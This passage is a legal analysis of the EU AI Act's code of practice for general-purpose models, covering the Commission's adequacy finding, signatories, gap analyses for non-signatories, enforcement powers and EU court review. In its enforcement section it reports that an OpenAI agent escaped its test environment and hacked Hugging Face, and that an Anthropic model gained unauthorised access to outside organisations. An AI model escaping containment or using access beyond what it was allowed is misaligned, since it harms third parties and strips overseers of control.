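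"Approved" should therefore mean "assessed as adequate under Article 56(6)". Recital 41 supports this reading, since it refers to providers relying on codes "assessed as adequate". A recital can't override an article, but this one only resolves an ambiguity, because the Act never defines "approved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also supports this reading. Under its Article 40, a data protection authority "approves" a code of conduct and the Commission may separately give the approved code general validity, so approval is the lesser step.

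Before the amendment, it was more open to argument whether signatories could use the code to demonstrate compliance without its approval by implementing act, because the Commission had been inconsistent. Its FAQ on the code linked the ability to demonstrate compliance to that approval, while its July 2025 guidelines referred to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. A signatory can now rely on the view in the guidelines with some confidence.

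### What the Commission found adequate

The Commission published its opinion, C(2025) 5361, on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission concluded the code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission noted that the code's 12 commitments have no formal key performance indicators, the numerical targets outsiders could use to check progress, but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now. Article 56(4) asks for such indicators only "as appropriate", so their absence is not a legal defect.

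The Board made its own assessment, which the Commission's opinion mentioned as still to come, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the new Article 56(6), the Board's opinion should come first, because the Commission has to take it into account. This change is unlikely to undermine the Commission's 2025 finding, because the Commission made it under the rules then in force, the Board agreed, and the amendment doesn't require a new assessment of existing codes.

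A code that "adequately covers" the obligations does not necessarily guarantee that whoever follows it has met them all. For the general-purpose code, the test is only whether it "cover[s] the obligations". Parliament and Council amended Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, at the same time, and there the Commission must assess whether adherence to a code "is adequate to ensure compliance". The difference in wording may be accidental, but it is consistent with the absence of a presumption of conformity.

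The code doesn't cover the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) requires each provider to publish. Article 56(2)(b) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for a code, but the AI Office wrote a separate template for the summary, which all providers must use whether or not they have signed the code. Signing the transparency and copyright chapters therefore does nothing to show that a provider has met this duty.

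The copyright chapter helps a provider show that it has the copyright compliance policy required by Article 53(1)(c). But CADE reports the Commission's view that taking part in the code doesn't replace other duties under EU law, particularly on copyright. If a newspaper sues because the provider copied its archive without permission, the court has to apply copyright law, and a good policy doesn't make the copying lawful.

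The Commission can revise its assessment. If it decided in 2027 that the security measures had become outdated, the code would no longer count as approved for that purpose. Signatories would then have to show alternative adequate means of compliance, probably by adding newer measures to their existing ones. A negative assessment would also allow the Commission to adopt binding common rules under Article 56(9), so companies that want to keep the voluntary system have a reason to keep the code up to date.

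### Supervision and fines

In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission (2025) promises signatories that it will focus its enforcement on "monitoring their adherence to the code". It also expects them to benefit from increased trust because they are open about the measures they take. An official who knows which measures a company has chosen can ask whether it carried them out, instead of first asking what it did. Because the Commission has announced how it will use its powers, it could not drop this approach for one signatory without giving reasons. But focusing on adherence doesn't exclude a wider investigation, and the Commission doesn't promise never to open one.

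The Commission also made allowances for the short time between the code's publication and the start of the duties. If signatories do not implement everything immediately, the AI Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments" and will treat them as acting in good faith. Gil Gasiola quoted a stronger version in July 2025, in which the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" during what Gil Gasiola described as an informal one-year grace period.

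A company that relied on the stronger wording could use it to defend its conduct in that first year. It would be a weak defence now, because the year has passed and the weaker wording concerns only commitments under the code. The Commission also could not have promised that the Act itself did not apply.

When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101(1) requires it to take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice". The provision doesn't specify a discount, or even require that the commitments count in the provider's favour. For a company with annual worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million whether or not it has signed. Within that limit, commitments the company kept would naturally count in its favour. Public commitments that it ignored could count against it, because they would help to show that it knew what it should have been doing.

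Article 101(1) also mentions commitments under Article 93(3), which a provider offers during an investigation and the Commission can make binding by decision. Commitments in the code never become binding in this way.

### Signing only part of the code, and leaving it

The Commission lets providers sign the code's three chapters separately. A provider loses the benefits of signing for any chapter it opts out of. According to the Commission, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by alternative adequate means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

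Article 56(7) of the Act provides for the opposite case, allowing providers of models without systemic risk to limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties. The Act does not give systemic-risk providers an option to leave those duties out, so one could infer that they must accept the whole code or none of it. The Commission's approach is still defensible, since signing is voluntary and each chapter corresponds to different duties. A court case on the point is unlikely because the companies that sign selectively benefit from the practice.

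A provider without any systemic-risk model may also sign the safety and security chapter if it specifies which models it will apply the chapter to. Signing adds voluntary commitments but doesn't turn those models into systemic-risk models, so Article 55 still doesn't apply to the provider.

A signatory can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so signing the 2025 text doesn't commit a company to the next one. Twenty-six companies signed in the summer of 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21, plus xAI for the one chapter it signed, though the Commission warned that some signatories might not appear immediately. A business that wants to rely on its supplier's signature should ask which chapters and version the supplier signed.

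Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. It has its own rules of procedure and a published list of members. If the Taskforce agrees on what a vague measure requires, a signatory that follows that reading has good evidence of its good faith. The Commission would also find it awkward to reject a reading that its own officials had helped to reach. A court would give such an agreement little weight as an interpretation of the Act, because it would come from the supervised companies and their supervisor. Companies that declined to sign, such as Meta, are not part of the Taskforce.

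### How the code came about

The idea of a code came from France, Germany and Italy, which opposed detailed rules for large models in November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Neither Parliament nor the Council had included codes of practice in its position on these models. Negotiators added them during the closed negotiations, which helps to explain why the provisions on them fit together so loosely.

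The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It received 427 responses to its first consultation, and nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting. The drafters published versions in November, December and March and missed the statutory deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. Thirteen independent experts developed the text with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

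The unpaid experts who chaired and vice-chaired the four working groups had considerable freedom because, unlike the committees that write harmonised standards, they needed neither a vote nor a consensus. They could adopt a measure that most participants disliked. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could speak only in large plenary meetings. Article 56(3) partly justifies this difference, because under it providers may be invited to "participate" and other groups to "support the process". The AI Office chose the experts for their expertise, organised the work and gave the chairs legal advice.

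This history gives the code wide support, but no single body controlled the whole process. The experts wrote the code, the companies chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board found it adequate. National authorities had no influence because hardly any were operating yet. In *Snitem*, by contrast, national authorities had helped write the guidelines that the Court cited with approval.

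Anyone who wants to use the drafting history in a dispute can compare the published drafts. The chairs will be of little help, because they signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. In a dispute with the Commission, only the Commission would therefore have access to the full drafting history.

### Whether the Court of Justice could interpret the code

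In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had jurisdiction to interpret a European standard written by a private body. A builder had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which can make such material swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued for the cost of repairs, and part of the case depended on the standard, which covered this type of material.

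In October 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard, because it can interpret measures by outside bodies if those measures by their nature implement or apply EU law. It reasoned that the standard "forms part of EU law" because a directive attached a presumption to it once the Commission had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Commission had also requested the standard and supervised its development.

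The code shares some of these features. The Act provides for it, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission published a formal finding on its adequacy. Following the code also has modest legal consequences under Articles 53(4), 55(2) and 101(1). But the code lacks the presumption, which was central to the Court's reasoning. The Commission could add that Parliament and Council have since described the legal effect of codes as "limited".

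The Court would probably agree to interpret the code if a national court needed that interpretation to decide a case. The code has some legal effect, though limited, and the Court has interpreted weaker texts. In *Deutsche Shell* (C-188/91, 1993), it interpreted a non-binding recommendation by a joint committee on customs transit and held that the lack of binding force was no obstacle.

Such a question could well come from a contract dispute, as it did in *James Elliott*. Suppose a German hospital group buys access to a model under a contract that requires the supplier to comply with the code's safety and security chapter. After an incident, the parties disagree about what one of the chapter's measures requires. The German court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, and the answer would help courts in other countries read the measure the same way.

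Even an authoritative ruling on what a measure in the code means would not decide whether a provider that followed it had met its duties under Article 55. Likewise, the Court added in *James Elliott* that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock met the quality required by sales law. A text can form part of EU law without binding anyone, as recommendations do.

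### Whether the code helps to read "high-impact capabilities"

The safety and security chapter applies only to models classified as posing systemic risk, but its first appendix may also be useful to a provider that disputes the classification. According to Gil Gasiola, the appendix sets out the types, nature and sources of systemic risk. The sources include particular capabilities, such as operating autonomously or automating AI research. The appendix also lists four risks that every signatory must examine by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation.

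There is a reasonable argument for using these lists to interpret Article 3(64). Article 56(2)(c) expressly makes the "type and nature of the systemic risks" a subject of codes, so the legislators wanted experts to add detail to that concept. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the experts identified the risks correctly, the capabilities behind them are at least some of the ones that matter. The lists could therefore help determine whether a model has to match the most advanced models in everything. A model that leads only in finding software vulnerabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, which is a reason to think excellence in one dangerous field is enough.

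The argument against is that Article 3(64) requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced models, but the appendix contains no scores, reference model or date for that comparison. It lists subjects to examine but not the level of performance that puts a model in the class. Using the chapter to classify models is also circular, because the experts wrote it for models that had already been classified.

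The drafting history supports this narrower view. In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act itself defines systemic risk and that the drafters' considerations on the concept might belong in guidelines instead. When the code came out, Gil Gasiola observed that the Commission still had to clarify classification in its guidelines. There is also a constitutional objection to letting the lists determine who has to comply with Article 55. A revision of a voluntary code could then change the scope of a binding duty, although Article 51(3) requires a delegated act even to supplement the benchmarks.

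The narrower view is better on the level of capability, while the lists are useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to rebut the compute presumption. Good evidence would include general benchmarks, which show how the model compares with the leading models, and tests of the capabilities in the appendix, which show whether it is unusually strong in a dangerous field. Poor results on both would make a strong case, but poor results on the dangerous capabilities alone would not, because a model can be among the best at mathematics, law and programming while knowing little about pathogens.

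The Commission likewise can't prove that a model has high-impact capabilities merely by showing that it has some ability on the list. Many small models can use software tools or plan several steps ahead, so the Commission would still have to compare the model's performance with that of the most advanced models. Gil Gasiola expected that the code could become a "regulatory benchmark" even if some companies never adopted it. That is plausible for the methods of assessing and reducing risk, which the Act describes in little detail. When interpreting the definition of high-impact capabilities, however, a court would have good reason to start with Article 3(64) and to use the code, at most, to confirm a reading it had reached by other means.

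## Showing compliance without signing the code

A company that refuses to sign the code can still comply with the Act, but it has to show the Commission by "alternative adequate means" how it meets its duties. The Act doesn't define that phrase. The Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with those in the code, so it is unclear whether a company can really opt out of the code.

### Who signed and who declined

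The European Commission's list of signatories is undated. On 9 September 2026 it had 21 names, plus xAI for one chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed (large US companies) | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, ServiceNow |
| Signed (others) | Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
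| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not listed, with no known public explanation | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

In April 2026 the European Commission still listed 28 companies as signatories of the code. By 1 August eight of them, none a major model developer, were no longer on the list, and AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. According to its FAQ on signing, it publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, so a company may have signed without appearing on the list.

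On 18 July 2025, the day the Commission published its guidelines, Meta's Joel Kaplan announced that the company would not sign the code. His reasons were that the code creates legal uncertainties for developers and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

xAI announced its partial signature later that month. It said that it supported AI safety but called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

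The Chinese developers don't appear to have explained why they haven't signed. One possible reason is that many of them publish their models' parameters. If such a model has no systemic risk and a suitable licence, its provider is exempt from the two documentation duties and doesn't need a representative in the EU. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but with fewer duties to meet, it has less to gain from signing.

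None of these companies appears to have changed its position in 2026. Meta signed a different code in July, on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's announcement of the signatories. Meta therefore doesn't object to every code under the Act, but signing that one doesn't affect its duties as a provider of general-purpose models.

### What refusal leaves unchanged

A model's class depends on its capabilities, with compute as evidence. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to every provider of a model in the relevant class. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used well over 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, so the compute presumption covers the model whether or not Meta signs the code. Meta released the model in July 2024 and has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, the same deadline a signatory would have.

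xAI can reject the code's copyright chapter, but it still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In its guidelines, the European Commission points out that this includes finding and respecting "reservations of rights", by which copyright owners opt out of having their work used for text and data mining. If xAI thinks a measure in the chapter asks for more than that, it can leave the measure out and explain why.

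### What a non-signatory has to file

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider demonstrates its alternative adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". The Act doesn't set a form or deadline for this, or require the Commission to answer.

The Commission states in paragraph 95 of the July 2025 text of its guidelines that a non-signatory "will have to report" its measures to the AI Office. It also expects the non-signatory to explain how those measures ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against a code assessed as adequate.

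Only part of this comes from the Act. The Act requires a provider to demonstrate compliance, which it can hardly do without telling the Commission what it has done. It is less clear that a provider must report on its own initiative, since the Act could also mean that it must only have its evidence ready when the Commission asks. The gap analysis is only an example. A provider could instead go through Article 55 duty by duty without mentioning the code. It could also rely on technical standards, such as an international information security standard, which the AI Office may take into account even if they aren't harmonised standards under the Act.

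A gap analysis is still often the easiest choice, because the AI Office knows the code and can see quickly where the company differs from it. The company can prepare one in four steps:

1. Write down the duty in the Act, in the Act's words.
2. List the code's measures for that duty and the company's own measures next to them.
3. Mark each of the code's measures as adopted, replaced or left out.
4. For each measure it replaced or left out, explain how the company still meets the duty, and attach evidence.

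The first step, starting from the Act rather than the code, matters most because it lets the company show that some of the code's measures are only one way of doing what the law requires. Otherwise, every difference from the code looks like a failing.

A company can also follow the whole code without signing it. The Commission uses "adhering" to mean signing and implementing a code, so this company would still have to report its measures, but its gap analysis would show no differences from the code. For its Article 53 documentation, it can use the Model Documentation Form from the transparency chapter, which anyone can download.

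### A worked example: reassessing systemic risks

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, including their sources. The law firm BCLP reports that the code's signatories must repeat their risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt their safety framework or their compliance with it.

Suppose a company that hasn't signed offers a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP through its own online service. It thinks that an annual review is too slow for cyber risks. Instead, it tests the model every week on 200 hacking tasks and repeats the full assessment whenever the success rate has risen by 5 percentage points since the last one. Its entry in the gap analysis could look like this:

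| Item | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Duty in the Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) |
| Measure in the code | Repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months |
| The company's measure | Weekly tests; full reassessment within 14 days of a 5-point rise |
| Difference | No fixed date for the full assessment |
| Why the measure is adequate | It responds to changes in what users can do with the model, which can happen at any time |
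| Evidence | Test results, dates of reassessments, changes made afterwards |
| Remaining weakness | The tasks may become outdated, so an outside specialist replaces a quarter of them every six months |

At release the model solves 24 of the 200 tasks (12%). In week 20 it solves 36 (18%), because someone has published a tool that helps it work through long attacks. The company reassesses the risk by week 22, blocks the tool on its service and checks the success rate again. If its next report includes these records, the Commission can see that the measure works and led to a mitigation. A signatory that did only the annual review might not have noticed the increase until week 52.

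The Commission could still find fault with this entry because the tests cover only hacking, while Article 55(1)(b) covers every systemic risk the model may pose. The model could become better at manipulating people without solving any more hacking tasks. The company therefore needs similar tests for the model's other systemic risks, or a fixed date for reviewing them. It can't leave out a risk merely because the list of risks is in a code it never signed.

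The company should file its report before release. BCLP notes that signatories must give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before they place it on the market. The Act sets no such deadline for non-signatories, but the Commission expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it follows a code. The report can include confidential test results, because Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

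### More requests for information and model access

In paragraph 95, the Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life. It explains that the AI Office will understand less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about later changes to the model.

The Commission can ask any provider for information under Article 91 and evaluate any general-purpose model under Article 92, whether or not the provider has signed the code. But it can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", so a non-signatory that files a thorough report makes such an evaluation harder to justify. The Commission can separately evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if the provider has filed a good report.

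The difference between the two groups may also be smaller in practice than the warning suggests. The European Commission's FAQ page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when those aren't enough. The office also has limited staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found its projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Signing doesn't protect a company from questions, either. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the first formal requests went to more than 30 companies, and the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both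 signatories, for more information.

### Whether the code is compulsory in practice

Critics argue that these differences leave companies little choice. The law firm William Fry thinks the code may become the default path and calls proving alternative measures "a far from simple task". *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on ai-regulation.com, argues that the code is built into the enforcement of the Act because the Commission must consider commitments under a code when it sets fines.

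The most serious form of this pressure is legal uncertainty, although Kaplan complained that signing creates it too. A signatory knows that the Commission has found the code adequate in general. The Act provides no procedure for approving a non-signatory's own measures, so a non-signatory may learn that they were inadequate only when the Commission opens an investigation. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports similar criticism from William Fry.

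The European Commission replies in its Q&A on the code that the code "does not impose obligations". On this view, a non-signatory faces more questions because it has shown less about how it complies, and it would face fewer if it showed more. This answers the complaint about questions well, but it does less to answer the complaint about uncertainty. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by telling non-signatories in writing whether their reports are sufficient.

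The Court of Justice has previously considered whether a voluntary scheme was optional in practice. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012), a German certification body had cancelled its certificate for an Italian company's copper pipe fittings. Certification was voluntary, and the company could instead have hired an expert to show that its fittings met the requirements. But this alternative was expensive and had no set procedure, so the Court considered it of little or no practical use. It held that the EU rules on free movement of goods applied to the body's certification work, even though the body was private.

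Alternative adequate means also have no set procedure, so a non-signatory could cite *Fra.bo* to argue that a court should look at how the system works in practice. The case wouldn't help it much beyond that, because it concerned a private body's power over access to a national market, and the Court didn't hold that an optional standard becomes unlawful when most companies need it. Almost all German customers bought only certified fittings, whereas Meta and xAI evidently think they can do business without signing the whole code.

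### The argument from equal treatment

A company that hasn't signed the code could claim unequal treatment if the Commission sends it twice as many questions as a signatory with identical safeguards. EU law requires an objective reason for treating comparable cases differently.

In *Arcelor* (C-127/07, 2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel plants but not chemical plants. The Court found the sectors comparable but accepted the difference, partly because the large number of chemical plants would have made a new scheme much harder to run. Ease of administration can therefore justify some differences in treatment. The AI Office can supervise a company more easily when it knows which measures the company has promised to take, so a court would probably accept that it asks non-signatories more questions than signatories.

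That reason justifies questions about matters the Commission doesn't know, but not a stricter reading of Article 55 for a company that didn't sign. It also weakens once the company has filed a full report. If the AI Office then asked for the same information again only because the company hadn't signed, it would depart from its own explanation in the guidelines and, under *Dansk Rørindustri*, would need to give a reason.

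A difference in fines is harder to justify on this basis. The Commission writes in its guidelines that commitments implemented in line with a code may count as a mitigating factor. If a signatory and a non-signatory commit the same infringement despite having the same safeguards, the non-signatory can argue that its safeguards should count equally, since Article 101(1) also requires the Commission to consider how serious the infringement was. The Commission could answer that the signatory made a public promise that outsiders could check. That might justify a slightly lower fine for the signatory, but hardly a much lower one for the same conduct.

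### Whether the code can be the yardstick for companies that never accepted it

The strongest argument against measuring non-signatories by the code comes from the Act's wording. Article 41 requires a provider that departs from a common specification to justify a solution "at least equivalent" to it, while a provider that doesn't follow a code needs only "adequate" means of compliance. Parliament and Council could have required equivalence here too, but didn't. A non-signatory therefore only has to meet the duty in the Act, and its measures can be less demanding than the code's.

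The 2026 amendments support this reading. A code can no longer acquire general validity, so it would be odd if the Commission could achieve much the same result by treating every departure from the code as a shortcoming. The Commission's own position that the code adds nothing to the Act also supports this reading, because if that is right, leaving out one of the code's measures can't in itself breach the Act.

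But the Commission may still use the code as evidence. Article 55 contains open standards, such as evaluation methods that reflect "the state of the art" and an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, and nobody can apply these without looking at what competent companies do. If most of the leading developers use a security measure at reasonable cost, a company that does nothing comparable will struggle to call its protection adequate. This applies even if the company hasn't signed the code, because the argument rests on what other developers have shown to be possible.

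According to the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Suppose a non-signatory's safety team had so little computing power that it could run only a tenth of its planned tests. The Commission couldn't fine the company for breaching Measure 8.2, but it could find that the company hadn't properly assessed its risks, as Article 55(1)(b) requires, and use the measure to show that the problem was well known and avoidable.

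This also gives Meta a way to test Kaplan's claim that parts of the code go beyond the Act. The measure on external evaluators is a good candidate. Meta could state that it did not follow the measure, show that its own evaluations are state of the art, and leave the Commission to explain what more the Act requires.

### A two-tier system

Critics also object that the Commission has created two classes of provider with the same legal duties. (The tiers in Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, are something else: the basic duties for all providers and the extra ones for systemic risk, a division made by the Act.)

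The best evidence for the criticism is how the Commission planned to treat companies in the first year. In its Q&A, last updated on 20 July 2026, it offered close collaboration "in particular with providers who adhere to the Code", and it promised first-year leniency only to signatories. But the difference had little practical effect, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone before August 2026. In the guidelines, it also offered help to every provider that contacted the AI Office, and special consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model.

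Some campaigners worry that the Commission may be too trusting, including towards signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission fully enforces both the Act and the code. In their letter, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission can't enforce the code as it enforces the Act, but their point about verification is good. If the AI Office can't check what companies tell it, a signatory may get more trust than a non-signatory with better safeguards.

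The two-tier system is probably hardest on small companies. Meta can pay lawyers to prepare a gap analysis and argue about it for years, while a company with 20 employees may sign because that is cheaper. If it objects to only one chapter, it can sign part of the code, as xAI did, and prepare its own justification only for the duties in the chapter it leaves out.

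## Taking a disputed reading from the AI Office to the EU courts

A provider and the AI Office can argue by letter about what the Act means, but a court can usually rule only after the Commission has adopted a binding decision. The Commission has had the powers to adopt one since 2 August 2026.

### The Commission's powers

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

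Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers did. If it appoints outside experts, it must check their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert who isn't independent.

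Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter is the duty to appoint an EU representative). It can require measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The power to ask for compliance doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. If a provider's cybersecurity is poor, the Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order improvements, though it could apparently restrict the model or impose a fine without one.

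Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €20 million, that maximum would be three quarters of a year's revenue, although Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the Commission's file only at this stage. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the documents without redactions, but neither they nor the provider can see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. A company that disputes paragraph 117 of the guidelines therefore can't expect to see the Commission's internal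 notes on why the Commission included discarded samples.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Each information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court doesn't count.

In the same regulation, the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement. This power may not survive a court challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures and the Act authorised the Commission to adopt only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. But the Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in the competition rules of the time.

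### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not send one to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

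According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information" and showed that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. It also expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If Mätzler describes this last expectation exactly, it is slightly too broad, because the safety and security chapter is irrelevant to a provider without a systemic-risk model.

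The most serious inquiry so far concerns two incidents that became public in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

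Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

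On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or ordered any corrective measure under Chapter V, and no case about the chapter appears to be pending before the EU courts.

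If these inquiries lead to the first judgment, it may depend less on compute than on whether the Act covers a model's development before it is placed on the market. Article 2(8), as Osborne Clarke quotes it, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. Lawyers argue that this puts both incidents outside the Act. The Commission can answer that Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. It can also cite paragraph 22 of its guidelines, which treats everything after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model.

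Which side is right probably depends on what the companies were testing. If it was an upgrade of a model already on the market, the Commission has a good case that the exclusion no longer applied. If it was an entirely new model, the wording of Article 2(8) favours the companies, and the guidelines can't change that. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an agent that got out by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

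### Asking the General Court to annul a decision

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a company can ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. It has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus a ten-day extension for distance under the Court's rules. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the Treaties or other EU law, or misused its powers.

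Going to court doesn't suspend the decision. The company can ask the Court's president to suspend it, but must show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance asked for a suspension after its designation under the Digital Markets Act, and the president refused in February 2024. A provider that challenges a designation will therefore probably have to meet the Article 55 duties while the case lasts.

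The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. If the General Court finds that a provider's benchmark results were unreliable, the provider can't challenge that finding on appeal unless the judges plainly distorted the evidence. It can still appeal the court's interpretation of "most advanced".

Only acts with binding legal effects are open to challenge. In *IBM* (1981), the Court of Justice refused to review a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its case against a company, because it was only a step towards a decision. Applied to Chapter V, the case law gives roughly these results:

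| What the Commission does | Can the provider challenge it? |
|---|---|
| Gives its view of the Act in a letter | No, as a rule |
| Requests information under Article 91 | Unsettled |
| Orders access to a model under Article 92 | Yes |
| Opens proceedings or sends preliminary findings | No, but it can raise defects when challenging the final decision |
| Requires corrective or interim measures | Yes, very probably |
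| Designates a model as having systemic risk | Yes |
| Rejects arguments against the compute presumption | Yes, very probably |
| Imposes a fine | Yes, with fuller review of the amount |

A designation names the provider and confirms or creates duties for it, so the provider can clearly challenge it in court. ByteDance challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act and Zalando challenged its own under the Digital Services Act, and the court ruled on the merits in both cases. A company that notifies the Commission without contesting its model's classification is in a weaker position, because the AI Act itself classifies the model and there is no decision to annul.

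A court would probably find that rejecting a provider's arguments affects its legal position, even if the Commission argued that the Article 55 duties already applied, because accepting the arguments would have ended those duties. The same reasoning applies when the Commission refuses a reassessment under Article 52(5), unless it repeats an earlier decision without examining anything new. The courts treat such a repeat as confirming the earlier decision, and the deadline for challenging that decision has already passed.

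If the Commission doesn't answer, the provider can use Article 265 TFEU. It must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission takes no position within two months, the provider has another two months to bring an action for failure to act. This is useful for arguments under Article 52(2), since the Act sets no deadline for dealing with them. The action can only force the Commission to take a position, which may still go against the provider.

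**Information requests.** The title "Simple request for information" comes from competition law, where the Commission can either send a simple request or issue a formal decision. A company can ignore a simple request without being fined, though it mustn't give false answers. It must answer a formal decision, but can challenge it in court. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider for failing to answer any request. A provider can therefore argue that even a "simple" request is binding and open to challenge. The Commission can reply that its own regulation calls an order for model access a decision but doesn't use that word for an information request. That reply would be harder to defend if the Commission fined a provider for not answering, because the provider would have had to obey a request it couldn't contest.

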